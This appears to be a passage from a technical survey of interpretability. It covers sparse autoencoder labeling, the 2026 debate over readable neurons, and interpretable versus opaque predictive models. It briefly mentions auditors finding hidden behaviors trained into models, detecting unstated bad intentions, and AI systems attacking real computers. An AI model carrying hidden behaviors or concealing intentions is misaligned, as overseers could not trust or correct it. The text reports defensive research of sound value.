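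The "coff" feature affected the model's output in the same way. Given a prompt about a funeral at which five people lowered something, the model normally wrote about a coffin. With the feature suppressed, it used words such as "casket" instead.

When features had similar labels, the labels were also a poor guide to how the features differed. Layer 18 had five features with labels about coffee. Ronge and colleagues wrote a list of ten terms to suit each label and measured which feature responded most to each list. It was the intended feature for only two of the five lists.

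These examples were selected, so they don't show how often labels fail. Most of them show a problem with the labeling rather than the network. "Words that contain the letters coff" is an odd category, but anybody can understand it, and it makes sense for a network that receives text in fragments. However, no better label is available for the feature that is active on almost every token. It could be an artifact of the autoencoder or a real quantity in the network that nobody has identified.

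The sparsity penalty can also make a feature's label too broad. Paulo and Belrose describe earlier work in which a feature for words that start with L did not activate on "lion", which had its own feature. Suppose the network represents "lion" by adding an L direction and a lion direction at right angles, each at strength 1. Two separate features would incur a penalty of 2λ. One feature that points halfway between the two directions can represent the same sum at a strength of √2, for a penalty of 1.41λ. The autoencoder therefore learns the combined feature, and the L feature acquires an exception that nobody would guess from its label. The exception comes entirely from the autoencoder, since the network in this example represents the letter L consistently.

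A label that scores well in automated tests is not necessarily reliable either. Gerasimov and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which automatic labeling produced plausible explanations even for networks with random weights. When Bricken and colleagues scrambled their own model's weights, they got some features that were easy to label because they responded to single tokens, and others they could not interpret.

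### Tracking a concept without driving the output

Even a correct label describes only when a feature is active. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that researchers often treat such evidence as proof of a stronger claim. Their example is a language model's refusal of harmful requests. A layer's activations might predict refusal only because they reflect an earlier quantity that causes refusal by another route, much as a diagnostic network can encode race without using it. If changing the activations made the model refuse more often, that would show that they affect refusal on the prompts tested, but not that they are the only mechanism or that the effect extends to new prompts.

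Ronge and colleagues found features whose effects did not match what activated them. One feature was labeled as relating to pigeons and airborne topics, and it responded to the words "Racing Pigeon". When asked for an example of a bird, the model normally answered "hummingbird". Amplifying the feature changed the answer to "American Robin", and amplifying it further did not produce a pigeon. Slightly amplifying a tennis feature changed the model's stated favorite sport from baseball to soccer, and only stronger amplification changed it to tennis.

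Ronge and colleagues also cite a result from Anthropic's work on a larger model, Claude 3 Sonnet. A feature's activity poorly predicted how much the output changed when researchers switched the feature off. An estimate based on the feature's connection to the output predicted the change much better. Ronge and colleagues therefore want researchers to start from what a feature does to the output rather than from what activates it.

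A feature can be real and correctly labeled even if it tracks a concept without driving the output, so finding one doesn't necessarily mean the tool has failed. The mistake is to treat such a feature as an explanation of the output. Ablation can catch this mistake, and the Arabic feature passed the ablation test.

The opposite problem, a behavior with no feature to explain it, is harder to interpret. Sharkey and colleagues report that autoencoders trained on general text usually lacked a good feature for refusing harmful requests, while autoencoders trained on conversations had one. The network did represent refusal, but the first autoencoders missed it because their training data contained too few examples. When no autoencoder finds a feature for a behavior, researchers can't yet tell whether they used the wrong data, made the autoencoder too small, or are looking for a concept that the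 network does not use.

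## The 2026 dispute over whether language-model neurons are readable

Researchers need sparse autoencoders only if a network's own neurons are too mixed to study directly, as much of the field had assumed since the early 2020s. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata, who helped write *Zoom In* and now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers, including himself, had misread the evidence. He calls the essay a working hypothesis. Measurements and objections followed in November.

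### A second look at InceptionV1

The case for tangled neurons rested largely on two examples from InceptionV1, one of which was a neuron that responds to both cats and cars. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post* (2026), a newsroomamerica.com summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, Cammarata now thinks this neuron detects a V shape that cats and cars share. In 2020, he and his colleagues argued against a shared shape because the images that most activated the neuron contained whiskers and fur. A V shape alone doesn't explain the whiskers and fur, but it might if the neuron first detected the shape and later came to respond to other parts of the objects that have it. Cammarata thinks neurons usually develop this way.

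The other example was a car detector whose information seemed to spread over a set of dog neurons in the next layer. Cammarata and Chris Olah found this circuit in 2019 and thought later neurons could recover the car information from the dog neurons. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron uses that combination. He never saw another such circuit and knows of no other published example.

Researchers had found almost no readable neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1. Cammarata blames the network's design, which overloaded the later layers, and weak tools that made the result look worse. He retrained the network at the same size and on the same data, but with newer design features meant to help deep layers learn. He reports that 99% to 100% of the neurons in the new version's last layer are easy to interpret.

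He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. In a small one, a single neuron covers many kinds of car, while in a large one separate neurons cover particular kinds. Under the superposition hypothesis, a network short of neurons should instead combine unrelated features that rarely occur together.

This is good evidence that the messy last layer was avoidable. It is weaker evidence about why the original layer was messy, since a new design changes many things at once. The percentages also depend on somebody's judgment of what is easy to interpret.

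### From "iy" to "do it yourself"

Cammarata thinks most of the remaining mixed neurons result from what he calls recursive generalization. A neuron starts by detecting one thing, and during training it comes to detect related things, then things related to those. One language-model neuron first detected the letters "iy". It then came to detect "diy", which contains them, and later "do it yourself", which means the same as "diy" but doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only "iy" and "do it yourself" would call the neuron polysemantic.

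Someone trying to interpret a neuron can trace its meanings from one to the next if each developed from an earlier one. But if the network packs features together only because they don't interfere, knowing one meaning is almost no help in finding the others.

A few links can connect almost any two things. Cats, for example, can be linked to cars through cat's eyes, the reflectors set into roads. Such a chain is easy to make up afterwards, so the idea needs evidence that the intermediate meanings appeared in that order as the network trained. Cammarata says he has looked for this evidence. He retrained InceptionV1 in its original design, which still produced messy late layers, and followed the least readable neurons he could find. He reports that they spread to related meanings. He and his colleagues had first described the idea in a 2021 paper, before he had watched neurons develop during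 training.

### What the 90% counts

Cammarata's headline estimate is about "poles", and it takes a little arithmetic to see what they are. A neuron in most current language models computes two weighted sums of its inputs, a gate g and a second sum u, and its activation is

a = SiLU(g) · u, where SiLU(z) = z/(1 + e⁻ᶻ).

SiLU is a smoothed version of ReLU. If g = 3, SiLU(g) is about 2.86, so the activation is about 5.7 when u = 2 and about −5.7 when u = −2. If g = −3, the gate is nearly closed, and the activation is only about 0.3 in size for either value of u. So the neuron can be strongly positive for some inputs and strongly negative for others, and each of these signs is called a pole.

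In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, Cammarata and his colleagues estimated that about 90% of poles have one main job, often with a few small, related ones. About 7% have two related jobs, and the researchers do not yet understand the other 2% to 4%. Counting by pole makes the model look more readable than counting by neuron would, because a neuron that responded to shipwrecks at one pole and tax law at the other would count as two readable poles. If 10% of poles lack a single main job, as many as 20% of neurons could have at least one such pole.

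The figure also depends on which activations are considered too weak to count. One neuron responds strongly to the *Titanic*, and more weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Some of its apparently unrelated activations came just before the word "boat", which the labeling tool had missed because it used only the preceding text. Cammarata examined some sets more closely, counting only strong activations, and found about 97% of cases free of arbitrary mixtures, but these samples were small. He included an overall number mainly because early readers felt lost without one.

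In 2023 an OpenAI project that Cammarata had started found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. The 2026 estimate is about fifty times as high, but the two figures can't be compared directly because the models, tools and tests were different. The OpenAI project had a language model describe each neuron and scored how well the description predicted the neuron's activations. The 2026 estimate is based on whether the things that activate a pole belong together. The "do it yourself" neuron could pass the 2026 test but fail OpenAI's if its description mentioned only the letters "iy".

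### Switching off the weak activations

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) supplied the measurements that the essay lacked in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. Cammarata is one of the paper's five authors, all at Goodfire. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which each hidden layer consists of many small groups of neurons called experts. A router picks a few experts for each token.

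The first test was an ablation. For each token, the researchers kept the strongest 7.8% of the activations in the chosen experts (320 of 4,096 in each layer) and set the rest to zero. The model's loss rose by 2.9%. If the loss was originally 2, it would rise to 2.058, and the model would give the right next token about 94% as much probability as before. Because removing over nine tenths of the activations raised the loss so little, researchers can concentrate on the strong ones, which are also the easiest to describe.

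The 2.9% is an average, though, so it could hide large errors on a few tokens. If the cut raised the loss on one token in a thousand from 2 to 20 and left the rest unchanged, the average would rise by 0.018, or 0.9%, well within the 2.9%. Weak activations seem to matter for reasoning, since Tigges and colleagues devote part of the paper to restoring it with "double-negative" activations, in which both of a neuron's sums are negative. The test also doesn't measure whether anyone can understand the 320 activations that remain.

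Tigges and colleagues traced the circuits around individual neurons to find which earlier neurons drive an activation and which later ones it affects. They then grouped the activations that worked in the same way into "modes". Most neurons had only one mode, or one that accounted for nearly all of the neuron's effect. A neuron for Colorado, for instance, has a rare second mode for tornadoes. Comparing circuits is more careful than asking a person whether two texts seem related, but the number of modes still depends on how finely one groups the circuits. They also say that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

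### Predicting a neuron from its description

Tigges and colleagues then had AI agents experiment on neurons and write a description of each, which they tested in three ways. In the first test, a second model used the description to predict whether the neuron would fire in a given passage. It was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text.

Random passages are easy to tell apart from those that activate a neuron. The autoencoder feature that responded to the letters "coff" would pass this test with the label "coffee", because few random passages mention coffins. The judge would also make many false identifications when a neuron rarely fires. If a neuron fires strongly in one passage in a thousand, a million passages contain 1,000 real cases. A judge that is right 95% of the time on both kinds of passage would find 950 of them, but would also flag 49,950 passages in which the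 neuron is silent. Fewer than one in fifty of the flagged passages would be real cases. The 95% accuracy shows that the descriptions are about the right subject, which researchers couldn't say for most neurons in 2023, but not that they are precise.

The second test is harder to pass with a vague description. The researchers switched a neuron off, had a model predict its activation on each token from the description, and substituted those predictions for the real values. For strong activations, this reversed 73% of the damage that could be reversed. If switching off a neuron raises the loss by 0.010, and 0.008 of that is recoverable, the substitution lowers the loss by a little under 0.006. A description that got the subject right but was wrong about which tokens activate the neuron would do much worse. But the test replaced only one neuron at a time, and a full explanation would have to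 replace many at once, with each one's errors affecting the next.

In the third test, the descriptions helped a model write texts that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of ten billion tokens. So the descriptions capture something that drives the neurons, beyond summarizing the examples an agent happened to see. But an incomplete description can still pass. For example, a description of the Colorado neuron could omit tornadoes, because a text full of references to Colorado would be enough to pass the test.

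### Judging a neuron by what it adds

All of this starts from what makes a neuron fire. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked instead at what a neuron does when it fires. The layers of a transformer pass information through the residual stream, a list of numbers that every layer reads from and adds to. A neuron with activation a adds a·w to this list, where w is a fixed list of weights. Whatever made the neuron fire, it can only add or subtract a multiple of w.

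One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B is active in a prompt about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and in another about John, the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases it makes "John" more likely. The neuron seems to respond to unrelated topics when judged only by what activates it. An automatic description of when it fires doesn't mention the name.

Shone and Dunlap used the J-lens, which Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, to find out what w stands for. The J-lens estimates which words a change in a hidden layer would lead the model towards, using slopes averaged over many positions in many texts. Using it, Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. They also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the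 outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model, so a researcher doesn't need a new dictionary for every layer.

The 1% figure is much lower than older work on polysemantic neurons would suggest, partly because it measures what a neuron adds to the output rather than what makes it fire. A neuron that always adds "John" counts as clean even if it fires for five unrelated reasons. That is fair for explaining an output, but less so for predicting when the neuron will fire.

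The J-lens also has limits. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that some positions in the average contribute very noisy slopes, and they built a version that mostly discards them. The more important limit here is that the lens gives its readings in words. If a neuron added "John" together with some quantity that no word expresses, the reading might well show only "John". The result is therefore weak evidence against features that have no human counterpart, the fifth obstacle listed at the start.

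*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), a companion piece by the same two researchers, tests neurons on practical tasks. Neurons picked for their apparent meaning generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search did. They usually did less well than classifiers trained on labeled examples, but using them avoids the need to collect labels. They did about as well as trained methods at steering, which means adding a vector to a model's activations to change what it does. They also helped an auditor find hidden behaviors that someone had trained into a model.

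### More neurons in larger models

Tigges and colleagues took their sparsity figures from a single model. In late November, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) reported the same kind of test on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion weights. The test allowed loss to rise by at most 2.9% and measured how many neurons each model had to keep per token to stay within that limit.

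Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the total number of neurons grew 36-fold over the same range, so the number needed for each token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Both trends also appeared, less steeply, in the other three families of dense models, which use all their neurons for every token.

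| Family | Sizes (weights) | Neurons needed per token | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

At ten seconds per neuron, a person would need about five working days to read 14,000 descriptions and about a hundred to read 286,000. That covers only one token, although many of the same neurons would presumably come up again for the next. The fourth obstacle is that the set is too large for anyone to go through, even if every description were perfect.

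The comparison slightly disadvantages large models. They usually start with a lower loss, so the same percentage allows them a smaller absolute error. For example, 2.9% of a loss of 3 is 0.087, while 2.9% of a loss of 2 is 0.058. This seems unlikely to explain most of a 20-fold rise. The study also measures how many neurons matter, not whether people can read them. The group says it will test the 90% claim separately.

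Tigges and colleagues had cut activations in the Goodfire model only in the experts that the router chose, not in a shared expert that is always on. When inneratom-ai included the shared expert, it found that the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons under Goodfire's rule. The model needs 12% if one ranks all the neurons together. Both shares are still small, but larger than 7.8%.

The group also found that much of the apparent selectivity of neurons in two mixture-of-experts models came from how the tokens were sorted. If a router sends one expert mostly legal text, any neuron in that expert will look like a neuron for law, however unselective it is. When the group sorted the tokens with a standard clustering program instead of the router, the neurons looked almost as selective as before. The group had not yet run this check on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, where the choice of expert depends much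 less on the token, so the finding may not hold there. It also would not affect the 90% estimate, because Qwen3-32B is a dense model with no router.

### Which texts?

In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) raised a shorter objection, asking what texts Goodfire had used. People first studied the insides of language models partly to explain and anticipate unforeseen harmful behavior. Such behavior tends to appear in unusual situations, so a description that works on ordinary text may fail where people need it. The post suggests trying made-up patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt, gibberish, odd tokens known to derail models, system prompts (a developer's standing instructions to a model), and prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. It also proposes, as a standard, that an explanation should let people predict the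 model's behavior better than they could by reading the prompt.

The post is a request for evidence and reports no experiments, so it doesn't show that the descriptions fail. There is still some reason to take it seriously. Shone and Dunlap cite a 2021 study which found that explanations of neurons change with the dataset. Similarly, image classifiers that work well on ordinary photos can fail on inputs chosen to fool them.

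### Where superposition should be expected

Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, suggests that superposition exists in the residual stream rather than in the neurons, which would be consistent with neurons being mostly readable. (MLP, short for "multilayer perceptron", is the usual name for a transformer's hidden layers of neurons.) She limits this claim to well-trained models that are close to full capacity, because a network with spare capacity doesn't have to compress anything.

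One of Linsefors's reasons is that the residual stream needs compression much more than the hidden layers do. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, has 32 layers of 14,336 neurons, about 459,000 in all, and they all add to the same 4,096 numbers in the residual stream. She thinks that superposition everywhere would cause too much interference between overlapping features, and that correcting the errors would probably take more resources than superposition saved. She also cites results from a method that splits a network's weights into components, in which the hidden layers had fewer active components than neurons.

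This is consistent with the toy model that made superposition famous. The five features in that model shared a hidden layer with no activation function of its own, which makes the layer more like a residual stream than a layer of neurons. So Elhage and colleagues could be right about how networks compress features even if Cammarata is right about neurons.

The autoencoder results are harder to fit into Cammarata's account, because Bricken and colleagues took their features from a layer of neurons. The neuron closest to their Arabic feature responded to a mixture of languages, which is the kind of coarse concept Cammarata expects when neurons are scarce. But another neuron responded to both academic citations and Korean text, and it is hard to see how one of those would develop from the other. Bricken and colleagues also found mixed neurons in networks where superposition was impossible, so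 the absence of superposition would not prove that neurons are readable.

### From readable neurons to a readable model

Several researchers who responded to the essay in October doubted that it changed much, even if its examples were right. The newsroomamerica.com summary includes three of their replies. Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch, a criticism that was fairer before Tigges and colleagues published their measurements. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who led the work on the clock-arithmetic network, found it interesting but didn't think it greatly changed the overall picture. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how the leading models work. There is no agreed way to measure that percentage, but Hilton's point doesn't depend on the exact number. Cammarata acknowledges that how much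 combinations of neurons matter is an open question.

Readable neurons remove one difficulty, because the weight between two of them no longer stands for many possible connections at once. The number of neurons and the way they work together remain difficult to understand. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, though those neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact. The connectionists of the 1980s would have recognized this arrangement. A person can read each neuron's contribution, but the explanation of a single answer is a long list of these contributions.

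The tent functions described earlier show that simple parts can be hard to follow in combination. A person can follow ten tents in a row only because somebody has pointed out that one rule repeats. For language models, researchers do not yet agree even on what the intermediate pieces are. An essayist writing as CarolusRenniusVitellius (2026) set out in *Slouching Towards Interpretability* to explain how training selects some circuits over others, and came to think that the main difficulty was saying what counts as a circuit.

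Two of the largest interpretability teams have moved away from trying to explain whole models. Google DeepMind's team announced in December 2025, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, that it had given up ambitious reverse-engineering as its main goal. It chose instead to work directly on problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI and to measure progress by experiment.

A year later, Lindsey (2026) described a similar shift at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update*. The interpretability team's main aim had long been to understand models fully by breaking them into readable components and working out how the components interact. The team now puts more weight on research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Examples are detecting bad intentions that a model doesn't state and tracing the causes of unwanted behavior after the fact.

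Lindsey's reasons are mostly about urgency. Newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so people learn less from reading their output, and recent incidents in which AI systems attacked real computers have created a demand for investigations. An investigator who wants to know what a model was "thinking" at one moment can use a partial explanation if it covers the part that mattered. The team is also studying model reasoning at levels of description other than individual components. The work by Shone and Dunlap, which came out of Anthropic ten days before the announcement, already moves in this direction, since half of it is about what neurons are useful for.

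## Pneumonia risk scores and whether accuracy requires opaque features

In the mid-1990s, a group of researchers decided not to use neural networks to predict which pneumonia patients would die. The networks were their most accurate models, but the researchers could not understand them, so they chose a simpler model that they could. People still disagree about how much accuracy researchers lose by making such a choice, and whether they have to lose any.

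### The asthma rule

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a project to estimate each pneumonia patient's risk of dying, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. On one dataset, neural networks reached an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs and converts the total into a probability. On a second dataset, the networks led by only about 0.02.

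The researchers also tried a program that produces if-then rules. It predicted less accurately than the networks, but anybody could read its rules. One was that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma have a lower risk of dying.

The rule that asthma patients were at lower risk described the data correctly, even though asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. Hospitals usually sent asthma patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that a smaller share of them died than of other patients. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that 20% of asthma patients would die at home but only 5% die in intensive care, while 11% of all pneumonia patients die. The hospital's records contain only the 5% rate. A model trained on them will rate asthma patients as lower-risk than average, and a hospital that follows it will send them home, where 20% of them would die.

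The networks had trained on the same kind of data, so the researchers assumed the networks had learned the same asthma pattern. They knew several ways to fix it, such as removing asthma from the inputs or retraining without asthma patients, but they were more worried about similar patterns they hadn't found. For example, pregnant women with pneumonia might also get especially intensive treatment, and a network might then recommend sending them home. So the researchers used logistic regression. It had learned the asthma pattern too, but as a single negative weight, which they could set to zero or make positive.

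Testing the networks on new patients would not have exposed the problem. Those patients would have received the usual care, so a model that treated asthma as protective would have scored better than a corrected one. The AUC measures how well a model predicts deaths under existing care, but the hospitals wanted to know what would happen if they changed that care.

### A readable model catches up

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to the second set of data, which covers 14,199 patients with 46 facts about each. They used a generalized additive model (GAM), which gives every input its own curve and adds up the results:

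score = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f₄₆(x₄₆).

In logistic regression, all these curves are straight lines. An extended version called GA2M adds terms for some pairs of inputs, such as age and cancer. It had 56 terms, one for each input and ten for pairs.

The score s converts to a probability of 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). An average patient scores about −2.2, which means a 10% risk of dying. A fever above 41.5°C adds at least one point, which raises that risk to at least 23%. A doctor can check every term this way.

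| Model | AUC, death from pneumonia | AUC, return to hospital within 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 | 0.752 |
| Random forest (many decision trees that vote) | 0.846 | 0.767 |
| Boosted trees (each corrects the ones before) | 0.849 | 0.784 |
| GAM | 0.854 | 0.780 |
| GA2M | 0.858 | 0.783 |
| Neural networks of the 1990s | about 0.86 | not tested |

The talk abstract *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* confirms that GA2M was as accurate as the best of the old networks. Most of its advantage over logistic regression seems to come from its curves. Medical experts had divided age and other measurements into ranges for logistic regression, and GA2M's AUC fell by about 0.01 when it used the same ranges.

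GA2M also learned to associate asthma with lower risk, but this time the pattern was visible in a graph. Two other graphs showed patterns that the original project had missed. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also seemed to protect patients, perhaps because they too led to earlier or more intensive care. A gap in the heart rate graph led the researchers to discover that the records gave a rate of zero for 91% of patients. Zero apparently stood for any rate that was normal or that nobody had measured.

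The second task in the table, predicting which patients will return to the hospital, had 3,956 inputs, and its GA2M had more than 4,000 terms, too many for anyone to study. Caruana and colleagues therefore sort the terms by how much each one matters for a given patient, which usually leaves fewer than a hundred to examine. So the fourth obstacle, a set too large to go through, can arise even in a model with no hidden layer.

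### Breiman's two cultures

In 2001, people who built predictive models usually believed that readable models predict worse. Breiman (2001) gave the best-known statement of this view in *Statistical Modeling*, while attacking his fellow statisticians. He divided them into two cultures. Statisticians in the data-modeling culture, 98% of the field by his estimate, assume that nature produces data by a formula of a certain form, such as a weighted sum plus random noise, and estimate the weights. Those in the algorithmic culture treat nature's mechanism as unknown and look for any function that predicts new cases well.

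Breiman objected that conclusions drawn from a fitted formula describe the formula's mechanism rather than nature's. If the formula imitates nature badly, its weights may be wrong, and the usual checks may not reveal this. He simulated data with seven inputs and a controlled amount of curvature, and standard tests did not reject a straight-line model until the curvature was extreme. He thought it was better to test a model by how well it predicts new cases.

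Breiman found that predictive accuracy and simplicity conflict. A decision tree sorts cases with a series of yes-or-no questions. He gave single trees an A+ for readability and a B for prediction. He gave random forests, which he helped develop, an A+ for prediction but an F for readability, because nobody can follow the votes of a hundred trees. Compared with a single tree, a forest cut the error rate from 5.9% to 2.9% on a set of breast cancer cases and from 17.1% to 6.2% on handwritten digits. He advised researchers to aim for accuracy first and then try to understand why the model works.

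A single tree doesn't represent readable models well, though. On the pneumonia data, GA2M, which is also readable, did better than a random forest. Breiman's results also varied a great deal between tasks. On a set of diabetes cases, the forest's error rate was 24.2% and the single tree's was 25.3%.

### How a false model can predict better than a true one

Shmueli (2010), in *To Explain or to Predict?*, argues that researchers often confuse two jobs. To explain, in her sense, is to test a theory about causes, so the model should match the real mechanism as closely as possible. To predict is to get new cases right, by whatever means. The two jobs call for different models because the expected squared error of a prediction has three parts:

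expected error = noise + bias² + variance.

Noise is the variation that no model could predict from the inputs. Bias is how far off the predictions would be on average if researchers refit the model to many new samples. Variance is how much the predictions would change from one sample to the next. A model needs low bias to explain well, but it can predict well with more bias if the total error from all three sources is low.

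Suppose age and diet both affect blood pressure. Relative to a known average, older patients are 5 points higher and younger ones 5 points lower, while a salty diet adds 1 point and a bland diet subtracts 1. Other factors add random variation with a standard deviation of 10 points, so the noise variance is 10² = 100. The true model estimates the effects of both age and diet. The false model ignores diet, so it is off by 1 point either way and its squared bias is 1. If the sample has equal numbers of patients with each combination of age and diet, estimating one effect from n patients adds a variance of 100/n.

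| Model | Noise | Bias² | Variance | Expected error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True, 20 patients | 100 | 0 | 10 | 110 |
| False, 20 patients | 100 | 1 | 5 | 106 |
| True, 400 patients | 100 | 0 | 0.5 | 100.5 |
| False, 400 patients | 100 | 1 | 0.25 | 101.25 |

With 20 patients, the model that ignores salt predicts better, even though salt does raise blood pressure. The true model estimates salt's small effect from very little data, and the errors in that estimate hurt its predictions more than leaving salt out would. With 400 patients, the true model predicts better. Shmueli lists the conditions that favor a false model like this: noisy data, small omitted effects, closely correlated inputs, and small samples.

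Better prediction doesn't prove that a model is truer, or that it is opaque, since the simpler model is also the better predictor in the small sample. A network with thousands of adjustable weights can have very little bias, but it usually needs a lot of data to keep its variance down. With small samples, a readable model may predict better just because its variance is lower.

Shmueli also sees a scientific use for predictors that nobody understands, which is to give a rough idea of how predictable something is. If a theory predicts far less well than the best available model, there is probably something left to discover. This may be true of the retinal measurements, which predict sex less well than the best network does.

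### Rudin and the many equally good models

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, calls it a myth that accuracy and readability must conflict. She argues that complex and simple methods often perform about equally well on tables whose columns are already meaningful. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the methods' performance differed by at most 1%. Reading the models helped her team find mistakes in the data and in their assumptions, and fixing these mistakes improved accuracy more than any change of method.

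Her best-known example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that uses more than 130 factors to help US courts estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. A program called CORELS found three rules that do about as well on data from Broward County, Florida. They predict an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offenses, and for anyone with more than three. The rules also require fewer entries, which makes clerical errors less likely. If staff get 1% of entries wrong, 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one mistake.

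This comparison is weaker evidence about opaque features than it looks. Rudin notes that experts designed COMPAS by hand and that it is unreadable mainly because the company keeps it secret. Three rules that match COMPAS might still fall short of the best network someone could train. A 2018 contest run by the credit-scoring company FICO is better evidence. Entrants had to build an opaque model to predict who would fail to repay a loan, then explain it. Rudin's team instead entered a readable additive model, which performed as well as the opaque ones and won a prize.

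Rudin also objects to explaining an opaque model with a second, simpler one. If the simple model always agreed with the original, people could use it instead. If it agrees only 90% of the time, the explanation is wrong in one case out of ten, and nobody knows which cases those are.

Rudin argues that if many different models are nearly as accurate as the best one, at least one of them is probably readable. Breiman called the existence of many such models the Rashomon effect, after a Japanese film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same events. For example, there are about 140,000 ways to choose five inputs out of 30, and many of the resulting formulas may have errors within 1% of the best. Breiman also trained a small network 100 times from different random starts and found 32 distinct solutions with about the same error.

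That "probably" depends on the task. In the blood-pressure example, noise made up most of the error, so a true model and a false one had errors that differed by less than 4%. On very noisy predictions, such as who will die, default or commit another crime, many different models will score almost the same. When there is little noise, as in reading clear handwriting, a small flaw in a model accounts for a large share of its errors, so fewer models come close to the best. This would explain why Breiman's forest barely beat the single tree on diabetes but made about a third as many errors on digits.

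The argument also implies a limit on what people can learn from the readable model they choose. If a hundred formulas predict equally well but differ in which inputs matter, people can see how the readable one reaches its predictions, but they don't necessarily learn what causes the disease. Rudin says that an "explanation" in her field is about how a model works, not how the world works.

### Tables of measurements

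In *Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications*, Doohan, Kook and Burke (2025) reviewed 143 papers that compared the two kinds of model on 430 data sets. They found no consistent winner. Researchers in the original studies preferred the network for 27% of the data sets and the additive model for 19%, called 9% a tie, and gave no clear verdict on the rest. Networks tended to do better on larger data sets, as expected from the argument about variance, but that advantage shrank over the years.

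This supports Rudin, but most of the networks were small. Of those with a reported depth, 70% had a single hidden layer. The typical dataset was also small, with 1,400 rows and seven inputs. For the AUC, differences between papers accounted for 97% of the variation that the reviewers' other factors did not explain. A comparison's result may therefore depend heavily on how each team prepared its data and tuned its models.

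*TabArena* (2025) is a harder test because it runs all the methods under the same conditions on 51 tables, after careful tuning. It rates them the way chess players are rated. The leading method listed, a neural network called RealMLP, was rated 1569. The Explainable Boosting Machine (EBM), a descendant of the model that Caruana and colleagues used, was rated 1292. The 277-point gap means that RealMLP should beat the EBM about 83% of the time.

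The ratings, though, reflect only how often a method wins, not by how much. On average, the best method for each table had 14.4% less error than the EBM. If error is measured as 1 − AUC and the EBM has an AUC of 0.85, its error is 0.15. Reducing that by 14.4% gives an error of 0.128 and an AUC of about 0.87. The difference of about 0.02 is roughly the lead that the networks had over logistic regression on the second set of pneumonia data. A hospital might accept losing that much accuracy in exchange for being able to find another rule like the asthma one.

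On TabArena's yes-or-no tasks, the EBM trailed some popular methods by less. *xRFM* (2025) lists the EBM at 1296 and CatBoost, a popular boosted-tree program, at 1380 with default settings, so CatBoost should win about 62% of the time. The most accurate opaque models have since pulled further ahead. According to *TabPFN-3* (2026), the strongest version of that network leads every method outside its own family by more than 200 points, so it should beat each of them at least three times out of four.

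A readable model can also include a neural network. *XNNTab* (2025) uses a sparse autoencoder to turn a network's hidden layer into features that people can interpret. It beat other readable models on nearly all the tabular datasets tested, matching opaque models on some and falling slightly behind them on others. If these results hold on a benchmark as broad as TabArena, they will strengthen Rudin's case, although that case will then depend on the features being labeled correctly.

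### Images and text

When data comes in a table, people have already done much of the work of finding features. The pneumonia data included chest X-rays, but only as findings such as "lung collapse" or "pleural effusion" (fluid around the lung). Somebody had already described each X-ray in words, so GA2M only had to weigh the findings. A model that receives the X-ray itself has to find its own features in the pixels. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) similarly finds that additive models are competitive on tables, especially small ones, while networks do best with very large data sets and poorly defined features.

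Rudin thinks readable models can work for images too. Her main example is a network with an added layer of prototypes, which are pieces of training photos. To identify a bird, the network compares parts of the new photo with prototypes such as the head and throat of a clay-colored sparrow, and adds up the similarities. She reports that such networks are about as accurate as the ordinary networks they are based on.

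Unlike an explanation added afterwards, these comparisons determine the answer. But ordinary hidden layers still compute the similarity, using features that people may not be able to understand. A person can see that the network matched one throat to another, but not whether it did so because of the color, the texture, or a faint pattern of the kind that adversarial examples exploit.

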